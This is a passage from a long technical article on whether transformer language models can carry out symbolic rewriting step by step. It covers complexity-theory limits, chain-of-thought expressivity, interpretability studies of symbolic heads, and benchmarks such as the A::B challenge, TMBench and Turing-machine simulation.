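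Arithmetic has the same problem. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) translates Boolean formulas into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

```
not x    →  1 − x
x and y  →  x × y
x or y   →  1 − (1 − x) × (1 − y)
```

A transformer that could evaluate every arithmetic expression in one pass could therefore evaluate every Boolean formula too.

This limit depends on an unproved conjecture, and a proof seems far off. In their August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta list as open even the question of whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The limit also concerns formulas of unlimited size, so it does not rule out a transformer that simplifies every formula of up to, say, 200 symbols in one pass.

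### Many steps in few layers

It would be easy to conclude that a network with 50 layers can carry out at most 50 rewriting steps per pass. This is wrong, as a simple system for odd and even numbers shows. E stands for "even so far" and O for "odd so far":

```
E0 → E     E1 → O
O0 → O     O1 → E
```

The string `E1101` becomes `O101`, then `E01`, then `E1` and finally `O`, because it contains three 1s, an odd number. These rewrite rules describe a finite-state automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the input symbol it reads determine its next state.

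*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can simulate T steps of any such automaton with a number of layers that grows only like log T. The transformer does this by combining instructions before applying them. In the example, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "stay", so two switches in a row combine into one "stay". Each round combines neighbouring pairs, which reduces eight instructions to one in three rounds. A hundred instructions need seven rounds.

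Some automata need even fewer layers. One layer is enough to tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even, because attention can count the 1s and the feed-forward part can check whether the count is odd. This needs enough precision to hold the count, so it does not contradict the AC⁰ result. Liu and colleagues showed that a constant number of layers is enough for a large class of automata, which they call solvable. The exceptions include an automaton that tracks the order of five objects as they are repeatedly rearranged. This task is complete for NC¹, so a constant number of layers is not enough unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

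Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the five-object one, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they had not memorised the answers. But training was unstable, and many runs did much worse than the best.

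The learned methods were also fragile. A transformer trained to tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even, on sequences with about half 1s, made more mistakes when that share changed, and its accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Liu and colleagues propose that it counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd, which fails for counts it has rarely seen. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each symbol, did not have these problems, and neither did a transformer trained to write out each state and attend mostly to recent tokens.

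### A::B by counting

The bracket method for A::B, which matches the tokens of each letter like brackets, also fits into one pass in principle. The network can keep a running count for each letter, adding one for a token that ends in # and subtracting one for a token that starts with #. For the example from VictorTaelin's note, the counts are:

```
token     B#   A#   #B   #A   B#
A-count    0    1    1    0    0
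B-count    1    1    0    0    1
```

A token that ends in # survives if its letter's count never later falls below the value it has at that token. The A# does not survive, because the A-count is 1 there and later falls to 0. The first B# disappears for the same reason, but the last B# survives. A token that starts with # survives if it brings its letter's count below zero and below every earlier value. Neither #B nor #A does this here, so the answer is B#.

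Every part of this method is a count or a comparison, and a circuit can check all the tokens at once. Counting the survivors before each surviving token then gives that token's place in the answer. The circuit's depth stays the same for strings of any length, so A::B is in TC⁰. Li and colleagues proved that transformers with about log n bits of precision can solve every problem in TC⁰ in one pass, if their vectors can grow with the input and each input length can have its own network. The model still needs one pass for each token of the answer, but no intermediate steps.

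The number of rewriting steps is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do in one pass. Ten A# followed by ten #B take 100 steps to rewrite, but finding the answer requires only counting. A Boolean formula with 100 operators also takes at most 100 steps, yet Boolean formula evaluation probably falls outside TC⁰. Formulas with many nested levels are a better test of whether a model can carry out long derivations.

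A trained model may not find the counting method. In random strings, the counts usually stay close to zero, but a string with ten A# in a row brings the A-count to ten. A network that learned to handle only common counts, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, could do well on random A::B strings and fail on this one.

### What written steps add

When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token becomes input for the next pass. An intermediate result can then go through all the layers again, as often as needed. How much this adds depends on the number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out several cases, and Kolaitis and Sengupta bring them together with later results:

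| Written steps for n input tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every finite-state automaton, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve |

A chain of thought of only about log n tokens adds little. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains is only a power of n, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and pick the one the transformer would have generated.

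For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, with one written token for each step of the machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find out what is on the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, looks for the last time the machine was at that position, and reads off the symbol it wrote then. The proof makes several assumptions:

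- Numbers have about log n bits, where n includes the written tokens.
- Attention gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest.
- A position cannot attend to itself.
- The network can rescale selected parts of a vector, which the proof uses to test whether two numbers are equal.

Real models use softmax attention instead, which gives every position at least a little weight.

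Li and colleagues showed that T written steps are enough to compute any circuit with T gates. The transformer computes one gate per step, writes down its value, and looks up earlier values when a later gate takes them as input. A constant number of bits per number is enough, but the vectors must grow like log n so that the network can tell positions apart. The position vectors also contain the plan of the circuit, so each input length may need a different network. A Boolean formula with 100 operators would take about 100 written values, one per operator, much like a derivation that works from the inside out.

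They also tested this by training small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, which is what guessing among five options gives. With written steps, the networks solved the task well. Perhaps the written steps had simply given the networks more to learn from. To check, Li and colleagues trained another group to predict the same intermediate results without being able to use them as input, and it did not solve the task well either. The written steps helped because the network could compute with them. (Liu and colleagues' success with five objects came from networks of up to 16 layers, and they reported the best of 20 runs.)

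These results apply directly to rewriting because a computer can carry out a single rewriting step quickly. A chain of polynomial length is therefore enough whenever the derivation has polynomially many steps and its expressions don't grow too large. A::B meets both conditions, but expanding a product with the rule x × (y + z) → x × y + x × z may not. Multiplying out 20 brackets with two terms each gives more than a million products, so even writing down the answer would take too long.

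### Softmax attention and its price

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with softmax attention can imitate every Turing machine, which had been an open question. The transformer in the proof imitates a counter machine, which has no tape but stores a few whole numbers and can increase them, decrease them and check whether they are zero. Each token the transformer writes names one action of the machine, so the transformer can work out a counter's value by counting the tokens that changed it.

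The proof departs from real models by multiplying attention scores by log n, which keeps attention sharp on long inputs, and by allowing units that jump abruptly from 0 to 1. Counting alone also isn't enough when the order of the input symbols matters. For example, Jiang and colleagues showed that their basic construction cannot recognise palindromes. They fixed this by adding a relative position encoding, the same one for every machine, that adjusts attention according to the positions of two tokens.

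Order nearly always matters in string rewriting, and when it does, the construction is very inefficient. To turn a string into numbers, the transformer writes filler tokens until the text's length, written in binary, encodes where each letter occurs. A 30-letter string takes more than two billion filler tokens. The proof shows that a softmax transformer can in principle compute anything, but this construction is impractical to run.

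Jiang and colleagues give a more encouraging guarantee about learning. If an idealised learner prefers simple transformers and sees all inputs up to a large enough length, it finds a transformer that is right for inputs of every length. They also trained real networks on arithmetic problems, such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplication, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. On inputs of 201 to 300 tokens, accuracy was at least 99.7% for numbers written as rows of identical symbols. For binary numbers, it was 100% with the special position encoding and 0% without it.

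### From a possible network to a trained one

All these theorems describe networks that could exist. Predicting what a real model will do also requires knowing whether training finds such a network. The idealised learner differs from the training procedure that companies use, and the guarantee doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. Liu and colleagues' runs show that the same training procedure can find a good solution in one run and miss it in the next.

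Merrill and Sabharwal also point out in their 2022 paper that their result applies only to sufficiently long inputs. Up to any given length, a large enough network could store every answer in a table, although it would have to be impractically wide. The theory therefore doesn't predict how long a Boolean formula must be before a particular model starts to fail. If a model fails at 40 symbols, the cause may well be its training rather than the TC⁰ limit.

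In the proofs, the network also computes every token correctly, so a longer chain is no less reliable. Real models make random errors, and even rare ones add up over a long derivation. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, had four recent models simulate random Turing machines, and accuracy fell sharply after about 20 steps. This does not contradict the theorems, which concern what a network can do with the best possible settings.

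### Variables inside a large model

To apply a rule such as xor(x, x) → F, a model has to keep track of what x stands for. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this ability inside Llama3-70B, a model with public weights. They gave it two examples of a pattern made from random words and an incomplete third. The last word of each pattern repeats either the first word (ABA, as in "cat dog cat") or the second (ABB). The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

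Yang and colleagues then copied internal activity from one prompt into another, a method known as activation patching. Their prompts came in pairs like this one (with a single example here to keep it short):

```
Prompt 1 (ABA):   cat dog cat,   sun hat ...   answer: sun
Prompt 2 (ABB):   dog cat cat,   hat sun ...   answer: sun
```

In both prompts, the example ends with "cat" and the right answer is "sun". But the final "cat" plays role A in prompt 1 and role B in prompt 2. If the model represents these roles, then copying its activity at that word from prompt 2 into prompt 1 should make it complete "sun hat" with "hat". This is a clever design, because "hat" is the right answer to neither prompt, so the model can't produce it just by copying the other prompt's word or answer. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues compared the scores that the model gives to the two words before it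 chooses one:

```
effect = (score of "hat" − score of "sun") after patching
       − (score of "hat" − score of "sun") before patching
```

They applied this to individual attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights. Three groups of heads had the expected effects. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words of an example and mark the last one as an A or a B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the examples to predict which role comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has this role in the incomplete example. (Yang and colleagues found the retrieval heads with different pairs, in which the rule stayed the same and the last two words changed places.)

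For each of the three groups, switching off the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Switching off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers had the same result only when almost all of them were off. The symbolic induction heads were also mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.13.

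The roles were not completely abstract, however, because the activity of the first two groups still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why language models sometimes reason better about some content than about other content with the same structure.

### When such mechanisms develop

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on similar patterns to see what makes these mechanisms appear. They calculated the average activity at the third word for ABA examples and for ABB examples. In a new prompt, they then subtracted one average and added the other, without changing any words. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that the other rule would give. It depended strongly on the variety of the training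 data:

| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Different training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Different symbols, with two rules | 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Different rules, with 100 symbols | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Symbols that always had the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

With only 200 training prompts, the networks also failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is expected. In the last row, where every symbol always had the same role in training, the networks still got nearly everything right on new prompts of the same kind, although their flip rate was close to zero. They could do this by learning which symbols were As and which were Bs. When Li and Webb swapped the symbols' roles, networks trained with fixed roles and 100 symbols failed, while networks trained with a much larger set of symbols still succeeded. Ordinary test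 scores would not have revealed this difference, and a rewriting test that always uses the same few symbols in the same roles could miss it too.

More training sometimes helped. Li and Webb measured the flip rates in the table's symbol and rule comparisons when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained networks with 50 or 100 symbols well past that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply.

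Even a plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to master the task. The prompts had only five symbols, so this result doesn't show that attention is unnecessary for long expressions.

Li and Webb found similar results on a task closer to looking up the value of a variable. The network reads two pairs and a name, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and must answer "tall". Earlier work had suggested that language models solve such tasks by giving a name and its attribute the same internal label. Swapping these labels changed the answer in 100% of cases when symbols could be either names or attributes during training, but in only 44% when each symbol was always one or the other.

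The small transformers reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found in Llama3-70B. They developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule differently, by gradually rotating the vectors at the final position until the right word was in the place that determines the output. Li and Webb's results therefore provide little evidence about why large models develop the other two kinds of heads.

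### What an intervention can establish

Finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, but interventions give stronger evidence. If changing only the activity that seems to represent a role changes the answer in the predicted way, that activity affects the answer, at least on the prompts tested. The change from "sun" to "hat" is hard to explain if the model only remembers which words tend to occur together.

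But an intervention doesn't rule out that the model has other ways to get the answer, or that it uses a different mechanism elsewhere. Yang and colleagues patched 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain what goes wrong in the other 5%. Switching off heads has a similar weakness, because the heads may also do other work that the task needs. A high flip rate also doesn't explain how a network works. Li and Webb's intervention worked every time on the network without attention, but they say they don't know how that network implements the roles.

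The patterns are also much simpler than those in most rewriting tasks. Each variable stands for a single word, and the model applies the rule once. In a term rewriting task, x may stand for an expression of 50 tokens that contains other redexes. Neither study tested whether the same heads can handle such a variable, or whether they still work after 30 steps.

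## Experiments in carrying out given rules step by step

### The A::B prize challenge

In April 2024, VictorTaelin offered $10,000 for a prompt that would get a language model to solve A::B. VictorTaelin had publicly claimed that GPTs, meaning all transformer models, would never manage long symbolic manipulations, however large they became. The original example had seven tokens, but VictorTaelin soon conceded that models could obviously solve strings of that length and set the contest at 12 tokens.

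Entrants could pick any public transformer model released before the contest and write a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, which could include explanations, worked examples or code. The model had to reach the answer in a single reply of at most 32,000 tokens, without running code, using the internet or training on the task. To win, a prompt had to solve 45 of 50 random strings.

Within days, by 11 April, VictorTaelin had announced a winner of the challenge and was awarding a smaller prize for the cheapest prompt that solved at least 10 of 12 strings. One entrant's GPT-4 prompt solved 11 of the 12 at about 15 cents each.

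One failed entry used a prompt that solved only 8 of 12 problems, but three of its four failures were replies cut off at 4,096 tokens, and only one was a wrong answer. Weaker models made real mistakes. After the deadline, a commenter tried Mixtral, a model with public weights, and reported that it often replaced pairs such as `A# A#`, to which no rule applies.

The claim was wrong for 12 tokens. Before anyone won, VictorTaelin had also predicted that no GPT would ever solve 20-token strings without running code, and the contest provides little evidence about that prediction. A 90% score on six-step questions implies 98.3% reliability per step, and at that rate a model would get through a 100-step derivation only about 17% of the time. A winning prompt could also contain a complete, tested procedure, so the contest didn't show that a model could work from the four rules alone.

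### Thirty steps in one reply

A year later, Wu and colleagues ran 35 models on the tag systems described earlier, in a test they call TMBench (short for Turing Machine Bench). One of their systems assigns EDABC to A, D to B, EEEDD to C, BC to D, and D to E. Its first four steps from the queue BAEEC are:

```
BAEEC      B is first: add D, delete BA
EECD       E is first: add D, delete EE
CDD        C is first: add EEEDD, delete CD
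DEEEDD     D is first: add BC, delete DE
EEDDBC
```

The queue grows and shrinks until step 18, when only a D is left and the system halts. The models had to write out the queue after every step, for up to 30 steps.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, completed 94 of the 100 systems without an error. Grok 3 completed 86 and DeepSeek-V3 completed 82. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters struggled even with the first step. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well whether the symbols were letters, digits, Greek letters or signs such as @ and %, while most other models' scores varied with the alphabet. Gemini also handled systems that delete up to nine symbols per step, but its score fell from ten onwards and was close to zero beyond 15. It may fail because each step then requires counting off a long run of symbols exactly.

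If a model's step reliability p is the same at every step, its pass rate on 30-step questions is p³⁰, and its average step accuracy should be

```
(p + p² + … + p³⁰) / 30
```

The pass rate therefore gives an estimate of p, which can be used to predict the average. The estimates are rough because 11 of the 100 systems halt early.

| Model | Pass rate | Implied step reliability | Predicted average step accuracy | Actual average |
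|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99.8% | 97% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 99.3% | 90% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 98.8% | 83% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45% | 97.4% | 68% | 72.2% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 91.5% | 33% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7% | 91.5% | 33% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 91.9% | 35% | 7.2% |

The prediction is within about four points of the actual figure for the first five models, but it doesn't fit the two Qwen3 models. A small, steady chance of error at each step accounts for the five models' scores fairly well, and pass rates as different as 94% and 45% come from step reliabilities only 2.4 points apart.

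### Did the reasoning models run out of room?

Some models that did well in a mathematics competition had surprisingly low scores. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer, and it shares a base with DeepSeek-V3. It solved 79.8% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 52.0% for DeepSeek-V3, yet its pass rate on TMBench was little more than half of DeepSeek-V3's. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 87.3% of the AIME problems but passed only 7% of the tag systems.

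Wu and colleagues normally limited replies to 16,384 tokens. Writing out 30 queues takes only a fraction of that, since one of their example queues has just 20 symbols even at step 30. But a reasoning model may work through the whole derivation in its chain of thought, check it, and then have to write it out again.

A reply that stops before the answer begins gets every step wrong, including the easy early ones. This would explain the Qwen3 models' results. Qwen3-8B passed 8% of the systems and had an average step accuracy of 7.2%, so almost every reply was either perfect or scored zero. But replies in a format the scorer couldn't read would produce the same pattern.

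DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini got many early steps right and then went wrong, much as we would expect if errors accumulated. A reply cut off halfway through the list of queues would look similar, so the length limit may also have hurt their results. A tester could check this by counting the replies that reached the limit and running those systems again with a higher one.

These odd scores also affect what can be inferred from TMBench about a model's other abilities. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between a model's TMBench pass rate and its average score on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They calculated it from 12 models, which did not include o3-mini or DeepSeek-V3. Across all 35 models in their results, the correlation is only about 0.52.

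### *The Illusion of Thinking*

A better-known argument about output limits began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy held up on small puzzles but collapsed on larger ones. In one experiment, the prompt included the algorithm, so the model only had to carry it out, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

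Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed the failures to the output limit. Solving a tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. At roughly ten tokens per move, the full list would take over 300,000 tokens, but the models could write only about 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models did well.

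The reply is right that solutions for the tallest Tower of Hanoi puzzles exceed the model's output limit. But a ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which fits easily. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first wrong move on ten-disk puzzles at around move 100, long before it could have reached the limit. Writing a program is also a different skill from carrying out its steps.

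Still, a steady error rate can produce a collapse without any sudden loss of ability. If a model gets 99% of moves right, its chance of a perfect solution is 28% for seven disks, 8% for eight, 0.6% for nine and practically zero for ten, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

### Is failure inevitable?

Wu and colleagues tested how many steps Gemini 2.5 Pro could carry out correctly on ten selected tag systems, prompting it to continue until it made a mistake or reached 1,000 steps. The earliest mistake came at step 16 and the latest at step 683. They conclude that a model of this type "inevitably fails with increasing steps" because it is autoregressive, meaning it generates each token from the ones before.

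If every step has at least some fixed chance ε of going wrong, the chance of completing n steps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The 30-step test implies a step reliability of 99.8%, at which the first mistake would come after about 485 steps on average. The long runs did somewhat worse. If reliability were constant, the chance that all ten would fail by step 683 would be only about 6%. Reliability may fall as the text gets longer, or the selected systems may have had longer queues than usual.

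But the argument depends on ε never falling below some fixed value, and being autoregressive doesn't guarantee that. By default, Wu and colleagues picked the most probable token every time instead of sampling, so a model errs only where it ranks a wrong token highest. The transformers in the theoretical proofs never make this error, but nobody has shown that training produces such a network.

Checking can also make errors much rarer. A model could carry out each step three times and keep the majority result. If its mistakes are independent, an error rate of 0.2% per step would fall to about 0.001%, and the average number of steps before the first mistake would rise from 485 to nearly 80,000. In practice a model may repeat the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller. VictorTaelin contrasted models with human calculators, citing a success rate above 99% on 20-digit multiplications, but people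 make mistakes at individual steps too.

The ten runs therefore show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a limited range on this task in 2025. They don't establish a limit for all autoregressive models. (A finite context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, does eventually stop any derivation written out in full, but for a different reason.)

### Turing machines, one message at a time

Lima and colleagues tested newer models on a closely related task in 2026. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a current position on it and a current state, and a table tells it what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. If the state's name stands in the string just before the current symbol, every move becomes a string rewriting step. One of their example machines swaps S0 and S1 along the tape:

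```
Q0 S0  →  S1 Q0
Q0 S1  →  S0 Q0
Q0 _   →  _ Q1
```

Here Q0 is the working state, Q1 is the halting state, and _ is a blank. The machine rewrites the tape S1 S0 to S0 S1 and halts after three steps.

Lima and colleagues generated 116 random machines with two, four or eight states. The starting tapes had 8 to 64 symbols, and the machines halted after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps. The prompt broke each step into seven small actions, such as finding the state, looking up the table entry and writing down the piece of tape to replace. The model carried out one step, explained it, printed the new tape and waited for a message telling it to continue. A program checked every tape and stopped the run at the first error.

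Lima and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the four, did best, but its accuracy was below 25% from step 60 onwards. They interpret this as the model predicting a correct step only about 25% of the time.

That interpretation is mistaken. Because a run ends at its first error, their accuracy at step i is a survival rate, the share of runs still correct at that step. A model that got only 25% of individual steps right would have less than one chance in a million of surviving ten steps. To have 25% of runs still correct after 60 steps, the step reliability p must satisfy

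```
p⁶⁰ = 0.25,   so   p = 0.25^(1/60) ≈ 0.977
```

Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore right on about 97.7% of steps, on average, over the first 60. This estimate is rough because only 44 machines, those that run for 64 or 128 steps, reach step 60. The 25% survival rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, which corresponds to a per-step accuracy between roughly 96.5% and 98.4%. At 97.7%, a model would complete about one in 20 of the 128-step machines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did complete some of them.

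Its error rate per step was still about 11 times as high as on TMBench. The tapes may be part of the reason, because they were up to 64 symbols long and consisted mostly of S0 and S1, which would make it easy to drop or repeat a symbol while copying. Lima and colleagues found that longer tapes lowered scores, though by less than longer runs did.

The comparison between models needs some care. OpenAI's programming interface lets users choose how much hidden reasoning a model does before it replies. Lima and colleagues set only the temperature, which controls randomness, and the random seed, and left everything else at its default. Their token counts suggest that the default for the two GPT models was little or no hidden reasoning. In one of their two set-ups, every request contained a prompt of about the same length, so the ratio of output to input shows how much each model wrote per step:

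| Model | Output tokens per 1,000 input tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,740 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,160 |
| GPT-5.2 | 550 |
| GPT-5.4 | 440 |

The GPT models wrote little more than the explanation that the prompt asked for. Their results fairly represent what a user gets with the default settings, but not what the models can do. Writing more didn't always help, though. GPT-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro in the longer runs and was the only model besides Gemini 2.5 Pro to complete any with 128 steps.

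### Does a record of earlier steps help?

In the full-history set-up, each request contained the whole conversation so far, including the model's explanations of earlier steps. In the no-history set-up, it contained only the instructions and the current tape. All four models did better with full history, even though the next step depends only on the current tape and the no-history requests had less text to search. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse without history despite writing about two and a half times as much per run.

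Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier explanations help the model get the current step right by working like examples in a prompt, showing the model its own successful method on the same machine. Including them costs more because the interface charges for the entire conversation at every step. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average cost per run rose from 61 cents to $1.71.

Work on longer tasks seems to suggest the opposite. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models are more likely to make a mistake when the conversation already contains their own mistakes. If so, a long history should make them less accurate.

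The two findings are compatible because Lima and colleagues stopped each run at its first error, so the models only ever continued from a history of correct steps. If models tend to imitate the preceding text, correct steps should make the next step more reliable, and errors should make it less reliable. The benefit of full history might then shrink or reverse in a test that let models continue after an error.

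A direct test would keep the machine and the step the same and vary only the history. One version would show correct earlier steps, another would include a few wrong ones, and a third would show none. All three would end with the same correct tape, so an earlier error couldn't by itself make the next answer wrong.

This matters when comparing tests that stop at the first error with tests that don't. In TMBench, a model writes all 30 queues in one reply and continues past its mistakes. Continuing doesn't affect the pass rate, since a run with one error has already failed. But the lines after an error are weak evidence of how well the model applies the rules, because a step applied correctly to a wrong queue still gives a wrong queue.

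### Simplifying nested formulas

Tag systems and Turing machines allow only one move at a time. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025), in *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, studied terms in which several parts may be ready for rewriting at once. Their formulas came from logic, arithmetic, simple algebra and list operations such as taking the minimum, and the simplification rules are convergent.

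One system uses small neural networks that copy the structure of a rewriting engine. Given (12+(3−(4+5))), a network called the Selector finds a part that is ready to simplify, here (4+5). A second network, the Solver, turns it into 9. A third component, the Combiner, puts the 9 back into the expression, which gives (12+(3−9)), and the cycle starts again. Ordinary program code runs this loop, so the networks only have to learn a single round.

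Petruzzellis and colleagues trained the Selector on formulas with up to three levels of nesting and tested it on formulas with up to six, or up to 12 in logic. To help it handle the deeper formulas, they let each position attend only to its closest neighbours, because recognising a part that is ready to simplify doesn't require the rest of the formula. Networks with a wider attention window learned the training formulas just as well but did worse on longer ones.

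They compared a version trained on all four kinds of formula with two OpenAI models from 2024. They told GPT-4o to think step by step and took the most common of its ten answers to each question. GPT-4o did worst, especially on deeply nested arithmetic, algebra and lists. The reasoning model o1-preview did much better, and on some formulas of medium depth it beat the purpose-built networks. On the most deeply nested formulas of each kind, the main version of the networks, which has fewer than 19 million parameters, was at least as accurate as o1-preview.

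Petruzzellis and colleagues interpret o1-preview's decline on the hardest formulas as a possible sign that it lacks systematic reasoning. The decline is weak evidence for this, because accuracy would also fall on longer problems if the model performed every step with the same reliability below 100%. The comparison between the language models and the networks was also uneven. The networks had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from the same generators, and the researchers chose the Selector's settings by its accuracy on formulas with four to six levels, which are also the deepest levels in three of the four tests. The networks also had a program to keep track of the whole procedure, which the language models had to do themselves.

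The breakdown of the networks' errors may be more useful to test designers. In one version, the Selector wrote out the part of the formula it had chosen, and its most common mistake was to write something that wasn't in the formula. In a faster version, it only marked the chosen symbols in place, and this kind of error disappeared. Calculation errors remained, and in arithmetic they became more common when one network had to learn all four areas. Line-by-line scoring can distinguish copying errors from calculation errors, which a score for the final value alone would not do.

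The derivations were also fairly short. An example logic formula from Petruzzellis and colleagues has five levels and nine operators, so one with 12 levels would have about 23 operators. At least some of the difficulty came from individual steps, such as multiplying two-digit numbers, whereas each step of a tag system is trivial.

### Finding the right rule among a thousand

The tests so far supply only a few rules, all short enough to check at every step. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, put up to 1,000 rules in the prompt for larger models and up to 2,000 for a small one. The rules describe an invented world and make no sense outside it, so a model can't rely on what it knows. They add facts instead of replacing parts of an expression, but a question can require a chain of them, much like a derivation. One asks how many muddy livers a medium duck has after a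 huge cat believes it. In shortened form, with ⇒ for "then", the question needs these rules:

```
A believes B             ⇒  B enters the royal court
A in the royal court     ⇒  A is severely depressed
A severely depressed     ⇒  A gets 2 eternal souls
A gains 1 eternal soul   ⇒  A gets 3 muddy livers
A is a medium duck       ⇒  A has 10 muddy livers
```

The expected answer is 10 + 2 × 3 = 16. In the real test, these five rules are scattered among hundreds of others.

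When the number of rules written in logical notation rose from 100 to 1,000, GPT-5.5's average score over 11 kinds of question fell from 81% to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85% to 80%. The score of Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller and older model, fell from 63% to 40%. No experiment in this section includes a model newer than GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026, so the scores of the strongest models of December 2026 would probably fall less.

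Questions that need a single rule hardly suffered, but chains were much harder:

| Question | GPT-5.5, 100 rules | GPT-5.5, 1,000 rules | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 rules | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 98% | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Chain of two steps | 73% | 53% | 52% | 41% |
| Chain of three steps | 33% | 31.5% | 97.5% | 72% |
| Chain of four steps | 31% | 21.5% | 62.5% | 41% |

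Yu and colleagues also gave three models only the rules each question needed, to separate finding the rules from applying them. Accuracy was between 74% and 90%, depending on the model and on whether the rules were in logical notation or plain English. Searching through irrelevant rules therefore explains part of the difficulty, but the models still got many questions wrong when every rule was relevant.

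The test itself may have caused some of those errors. In the duck question, the duck *gets* two souls, while the next rule applies when it *gains* one. One model's answer distinguished between the two words, concluded that the rule didn't apply and gave 10 as the result. Yu and colleagues counted this as a failure to recognise that the words mean the same. But in a rewriting system a rule applies only where its left-hand side matches, and by that standard the model was right. The expected answer also assumes that a rule about gaining one soul applies twice when the duck gets two, and neither convention is explained in the prompt.

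Something besides difficulty also seems to affect Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. With 100 rules, it solved 97.5% of three-step chains but only 52% of two-step chains. Yu and colleagues describe 50 questions of each kind, enough to rule out chance for a gap that large. A careful reader of the rules would do worse on the shorter chains if they depended more often on an unstated convention.

The same problem complicates the comparison with DynaRule, the method Yu and colleagues propose. It stores the rules inside a small language model and trains the model to look up the relevant ones again before each step. With 1,000 rules, it scored 89%, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same measure, which combines both notations. However, DynaRule had trained on about 111,000 questions from the same generator. It could learn from their answers that "get" counts as "gain" and that effects multiply, while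 Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to guess both.

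## Experiments that give familiar symbols new meanings

The symbols in the experiments described so far either meant nothing outside the task, like the letters of a tag system, or kept their usual meaning, like the plus signs in a nested formula. Other experiments use a semantic shift, in which the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning without changing the structure of the rules. A model that follows the supplied rules then usually gives a different answer from one that falls back on what it learned in training.

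### One expression, two answers

Suppose a prompt explains that + now means subtraction and − now means addition, and asks for the value of (7 + 2) − 3. The new and old meanings lead to different results:

```
new meanings:   (7 + 2) − 3  →  5 − 3  →  8
old meanings:   (7 + 2) − 3  →  9 − 3  →  6
```

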